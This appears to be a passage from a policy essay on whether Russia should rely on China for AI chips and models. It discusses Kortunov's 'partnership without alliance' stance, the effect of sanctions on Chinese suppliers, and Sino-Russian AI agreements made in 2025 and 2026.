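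Kortunov also acknowledged that the most advanced models cost more and more, but argued that having the latest generation does not guarantee technological superiority. This view is convenient for a country without such models, but it has some merit, because a country can gain a great deal by using AI widely. Microsoft research from before the war found that 30% of Russian companies were actively adopting AI, compared with an average of 22.3% in the countries studied. Russia is also strong in nuclear power, although electricity cannot replace chips.

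Moscow also hopes to sell "sovereign AI" to other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) links this to a new law that puts Russian models under state control. Some governments may want the same control for themselves. Private customers are harder to attract because, as Kiselev notes, no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its data.

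For Russia, niches are a more realistic goal than technological leadership. Dąbrowska (2024), a researcher in Berlin, saw no prospect of a radical improvement in the country's technological position within a few years, but thought it could compete in certain sectors. Russia already has self-driving technology, a search engine that rivals Google, and voice assistants that Mironenko considers better at conversation than Alexa or Siri.

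The claim that strategy can make up for Russia's lag is strongest in military AI. A drone that recognises targets can run on a small onboard chip, and the state, as the main customer, can decide that cost hardly matters. This fits Kortunov's observation that defence industries adapted fastest. But most of the work is secret, so Markotkin and Chernenko had to rely largely on statements by officials. They also cited an analyst who believed that new AI-based command systems gave Russia a strategic advantage over NATO in the speed of decisions, but the failed advance on Kyiv in 2022 showed no sign of it. Military success would also hinder the rest of the field. Νιάκα (2026), in *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος*, an article on a Greek business site, lists high military spending, scarce chips and departing specialists among the obstacles to Russia's domestic technology.

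## Whether Moscow should align technologically with Beijing

Russia cannot openly buy the best Western chips or make its own, so China is the obvious source of AI hardware. Russian developers already use Chinese models. Kortunov favours a close partnership with China but rejects an alliance. He has never said how far Russia should rely on Chinese AI, so his view has to be inferred from his general advice on the partnership.

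### Close partnership without an alliance

In March 2021, as Foreign Minister Lavrov visited China, Kortunov called American pressure "an important additional incentive" for wider ties between Russia and China. He reasoned that President Biden, like Trump, was trying to contain both at once, and that neither country expected relations with Washington to improve soon. He suggested voting together in international organisations and coordinating information strategies, but did not mention technology. He also hoped that South Korea, a US ally and Lavrov's next stop, would resist Washington's "archaic bipolar thinking".

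Kortunov gave his clearest warning about Chinese technology in September 2022, seven months into the full-scale war, in the *Global Times* column *Russia facing China*. He complained that Western writers cast Russia as Little Red Riding Hood, who comes to depend on the Chinese wolf for trade, technology and arms until it swallows her. Many Russian writers instead cast it as Cinderella, with China as the fairy godmother who makes up for sanctions and supplies "critically important technologies". Kortunov rejected both stories, arguing that Chinese policy has always been "pro-Chinese" and that China's interests only partly coincide with Russia's.

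Kortunov concluded that "nobody can do Russia's homework for Russia". He wrote that Moscow had to fight corruption, free private business from bureaucratic pressure and invest in its people. In a longer version for the magazine *Global Brief*, he added better courts and support for innovation. He also argued that a more modern Russia would be a more valuable partner for China. His criticism of Russia was awkward to make in a Chinese party newspaper, but Kiselev later blamed some of the same weaknesses for Russia's failure in AI.

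His answer to the wolf story is weaker. He thought Putin and any likely successor valued sovereignty too much to surrender it to China. But a country can become dependent without anyone deciding to give up sovereignty, for instance when its banks and ministries each choose the cheapest system that works.

In April 2023, after China's defence minister visited Moscow, Kortunov described Russia and China as "equal partners" in security who did not plan to form a bloc. Russia had far more nuclear missiles, while China had advantages in conventional naval forces. He wanted their cooperation on global problems to be "as open as possible" to other countries, including those of the rich North. He mentioned technology only in passing, listing information and space among the resources that the world should manage better.

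Russia has less to offer China in AI than in nuclear weapons. But Wishnick argues in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy* that while the war has made China indispensable to Russia, it has also made Russia more valuable to China, especially because of its experience of drone warfare.

Kortunov went furthest towards integration in January 2024, when he urged Russia and China to move from "cooperation" to "collaboration". He explained that neighbours who swap spare wallpaper for tiles are cooperating, while an architect and an engineer who build a house together are collaborating. Trade had passed $200 billion in 2023, but about 70% of Russia's exports to China were commodities such as oil, gas and timber, whose prices swing. He therefore wanted joint production chains and thought investment should take priority over trade. He mentioned US limits on high-tech ties with China only as a problem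 for Beijing. In AI, collaboration in his sense would mean developing a model together, whereas a Russian bank downloading a Chinese model would barely count as cooperation.

He repeated this view at the World Peace Forum in July 2025, telling TASS that the relationship would matter even if the United States "did not exist at all". He also said that the two countries' interests differed and that they might compete in some areas. In *Sino-Russian ties a boon for the world*, a *China Daily* column from May, Kortunov (2026) again denied that either country wanted an alliance. He conceded that China's trade, investment and industrial cooperation with Russia lagged well behind its ties with the European Union and the United States.

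Kortunov's advice falls between alignment and hedging. He wants Russia to integrate its economy more deeply with China's while keeping other partners, above all India. In December 2020 he told Moscow not to treat China and India as separate priorities it had to choose between, and in May 2024 he called for closer consultation among the three countries. But hedging in advanced technology requires a second supplier, and he doesn't name one in any of these columns.

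### The junior-partner label

For more than a decade, Kortunov has resisted calling Russia China's junior partner. Goble (2015), in *Russia is now China's older sister*, reported an interview in which Kortunov said that Russia was no longer China's "older brother", whom the younger had to obey, but more like an older sister, whose advice one respects but need not follow. Nine years later, the question had become whether Russia had to obey China, and he denied that it did.

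In that August 2024 column, Kortunov argued that the usual signs of dependence don't show that Russia is China's junior partner. China is the largest trading partner of about 140 countries, and nobody calls them all its junior partners. Russia sells China mostly oil and gas, but it is adding other exports, especially food. It sells advanced weapons to China, but also to India. In his view, the only credible sign would be Beijing forcing the Kremlin to change its foreign policy, and he saw no evidence of that. He added that the West offered Russia no better alternative than becoming a junior partner of the United States.

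Russia does well on this test. Lozinskaya (2026), in *Putin-Xi summit reveals friction*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that Xi Jinping told Trump that Putin might come to regret invading Ukraine. Beijing called the report fabricated. If it is true, Putin continued the war despite Xi's doubts, which supports Kortunov's view.

But the test is too narrow, because a stronger partner can get its way without giving orders. Russia wants to build Power of Siberia 2, a 2,600-kilometre pipeline that would double its gas exports to China. The two countries signed a memorandum in September 2025, but Putin left Beijing in May 2026 without a final agreement. Lozinskaya attributes the delay to Xi's reluctance to depend on Russian gas for the long term. China can wait for better terms, while Russia has lost most of its European market and needs a new buyer.

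The comparison with 140 other countries is also misleading because most of China's trading partners, unlike Russia, can still buy advanced technology from the West if they dislike China's terms. Kortunov discussed trade, arms and military exercises in that column, but not Russia's dependence on Chinese technology, where his case is weakest.

### How dependence on technology differs from dependence on trade

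Russia found new buyers for its oil after 2022, but a technology supplier is harder to replace because customers build their own systems on its products. A bank that changes its AI model or chips has to rewrite software, test everything again and retrain staff. The supplier also controls the next version. Russian companies learned this in 2022, when Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support.

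Many of them then turned to China. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* cites a 2024 study in which 30% of companies found that "import substitution" had really meant replacing Western software with Chinese. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its own language models by further training Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Russian text and code. The bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost. When a new generation of Qwen came out, T-Bank moved its own model to the new version.

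Sber and Yandex have reportedly built some of their models on Chinese ones too. Euronext's *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model* reported Putin's boast in mid-2026 that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop homegrown AI models, but the companies' reported use of Chinese models makes that hard to take at face value.

Dependence on open-weight models is nevertheless the mildest kind because, as The Russia Program points out, nobody can switch them off. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen tomorrow, T-Bank could go on using its copy, although newer models would soon overtake it. The bank could also start again from an American open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, so Russia can hedge against this dependence fairly easily. A subtler problem is that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects, and a Russian developer who builds on one may inherit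 some of that bias.

Chips create a stronger dependence. Those already in a data centre keep running, but they wear out and become obsolete, and the software written for them may not work on another maker's chips. Rented computing power is the riskiest, since the provider can cut off a customer within minutes. Putin's fear that someone "presses a button" and everything stops applies equally to Chinese and American clouds.

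Russians also worry about dependence on China, which Kortunov presents as a mainly Western preoccupation. In 2023, Bloomberg reported on an internal assessment by Russia's digital ministry, which warned that Chinese companies such as Huawei could come to dominate the Russian market and endanger the security of its networks. *Moving towards technological sovereignty*, a 2024 article in the Russian journal *Baltic Region*, also describes growing technological dependence on China as a risk. Russia's security services were already cautious before the full-scale war, when *It's complicated*, a study by the European think tank ECFR, found that they used very little Chinese technology.

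### Chinese chips and secondary sanctions

Chinese companies are not always willing to supply Russia, because the United States threatens secondary sanctions, which are penalties on companies in third countries that deal with a sanctioned state. According to The Russia Program, the Russian government looked into having the Chinese companies SMIC and Hua Hong make its Elbrus and Baikal processors, but Chinese manufacturers were unwilling because they feared such sanctions. They could lose far more business in the rest of the world than they could gain in Russia.

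Russia is still trying to get Chinese chips. During Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to run GigaChat on them. Reuters noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the most advanced, Huawei's Ascend 950. *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that ByteDance alone had committed $5.6 billion to one version. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 units of that version in 2026, but too many of the chips from SMIC's factories were faulty.

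Huawei has been on a US blacklist for years and may have little left to fear from selling to Sber. SMIC, which makes the chips, may be more cautious. Even if both agreed, Sber would compete with some of the world's largest technology companies for chips that are already scarce.

With the Elbrus and Baikal processors, American threats against Chinese companies held Russia back more than any wish in Beijing to control it. Kortunov is right that "junior partner" is a poor description of Russia, because Beijing does not appear to be giving it orders, but his own term, "equal partners", is even less accurate.

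Ordinary trade has been far more resilient. PIR Center's *Russia and China* argues that China doomed the Western attempt to destroy the Russian economy by deciding to expand business with Russia in 2022. Fortune's *Days after Trump flies out of Beijing* (2026) puts trade between the two countries at about $228 billion in 2025, and China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) reports that it grew by 28.4% in the first eight months of 2026. These figures alone do not show that China has solved the sanctions problem.

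### What other Russian experts propose

In an interview from before the full-scale invasion (Kashin and Tolstukhina), Vasily Kashin, who directs an international-studies centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, set out a more precise hedge than Kortunov's. He argued that Russia and its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union had only slightly more than 180 million people, too small a market to make many technologies profitable. Russia should therefore concentrate on a few priorities and bring in foreign partners, including China. Until it could do that, he said, it should keep foreign suppliers competing on the Russian market so that none became indispensable.

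Kashin also saw opportunities for Russia in the rivalry between the United States and China. Chinese companies were moving research and some production to Russia, and Washington had no interest in pushing Russia into full alignment with China. He advised Russia to take advantage of both without taking sides. The advice was sensible at the time, but it relied on Western companies staying in Russia, and the war drove many of them out. Chinese companies are the most important remaining suppliers among those he wanted Russia to play off against one another.

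Dmitri Trenin, now RIAC's president, accepted more readily that Russia would lean towards China. Writing in the *Global Times* before the 2020 US election, he called the relationship an "entente", a basic agreement on many issues that leaves each side free to pursue its own interests. He argued that Moscow should seek "equilibrium" between Washington and Beijing, but not "equidistance". Like Kortunov, he thought Russia would hate to be anyone's junior partner or to be drawn into other countries' fights. His March 2021 article was headlined *China, Russia have to forge close bonds* (Trenin 2021).

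The two men disagree more about why the world is dividing. Kortunov expects economic interdependence to make confrontation too expensive. Trenin replied, in effect, that close economic ties do not prevent rivalry between powers without a secure political alignment, and that the US–China break had proved this. The chip controls since then support Trenin's argument. However, his entente offers no more guidance than Kortunov's partnership on which Chinese technologies Russia should adopt.

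The most detailed plan for AI comes from Alexander Kuleshov, president of the university Skoltech, and Evgeny Burnaev, director of its AI centre. In *Eurasia needs an innovation corridor for artificial intelligence*, Kuleshov and Burnaev (2025) proposed vouchers that would let Russian mathematicians train large models on Chinese public clouds. In return, Chinese researchers could improve medical models with Russian clinical data through federated learning, which shares the results of training but not the data. They also proposed sharing weather and climate data and giving doctoral students a supervisor in each country.

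They argue that the two countries complement each other because China has more AI scientists and far more computing power, while Russia has a strong mathematical tradition. They also point to existing collaborations. Sber and Huawei began working together in 2021, and their pilot project grew into a suite of 37 cloud services. Skoltech and the Harbin Institute of Technology planned a summer school in 2025 for up to 300 young researchers.

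This is close to what Kortunov meant by collaboration, and it gives Russia something to contribute. But the vouchers would move Russian research onto machines in China, where a provider worried about American sanctions could withdraw access at any time. Kuleshov and Burnaev discuss neither sanctions nor dependence. Joint doctorates and shared weather data carry much less of this risk, and Russia would keep the trained people even if relations with China worsened.

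### What the two governments have agreed

Official agreements have so far focused on diplomacy and rules. In a joint statement of May 2025, summarised in Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), Xi and Putin said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, with respect for each country's sovereignty and laws. They opposed using AI to preserve "hegemony" and disrupting AI supply chains, a clear reference to American policy. Russia also said it was willing to work through a Chinese-led group for helping countries build AI capacity and through a China–BRICS AI centre.

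The 2026 summit widened the agenda. Fortune reported that Xi promised to speed up cooperation on AI, and MLex's *China, Russia pledge closer AI, cybersecurity ties during Putin Visit* (2026) described plans for joint work on the digital economy and cybercrime. Lozinskaya found that the AI pledges extended to military uses, which goes beyond what Kortunov has proposed. Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026) still defined the relationship as one of "non-alliance" and not directed against any third country, which is also Kortunov's position.

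In July, Russia, China and more than 25 other countries signed an agreement to found a world organisation for AI cooperation, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). In October the two prime ministers agreed to follow AI development together and exchange experience in regulating it. The Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), stressed that their communiqué upheld each country's right to make its own rules. That matters to Moscow because a law Putin signed in July sets requirements for Russian models and defines "sovereign" and "national" ones.

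Neither Xinhua's report on the 2025 statement nor China Daily's report on the October meeting mentioned a Chinese promise to supply chips. In September 2026, four months after raising the matter in Beijing, Gref told reporters that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones. According to Kommersant (2026), he said this was because Chinese companies had all the computing power they needed.
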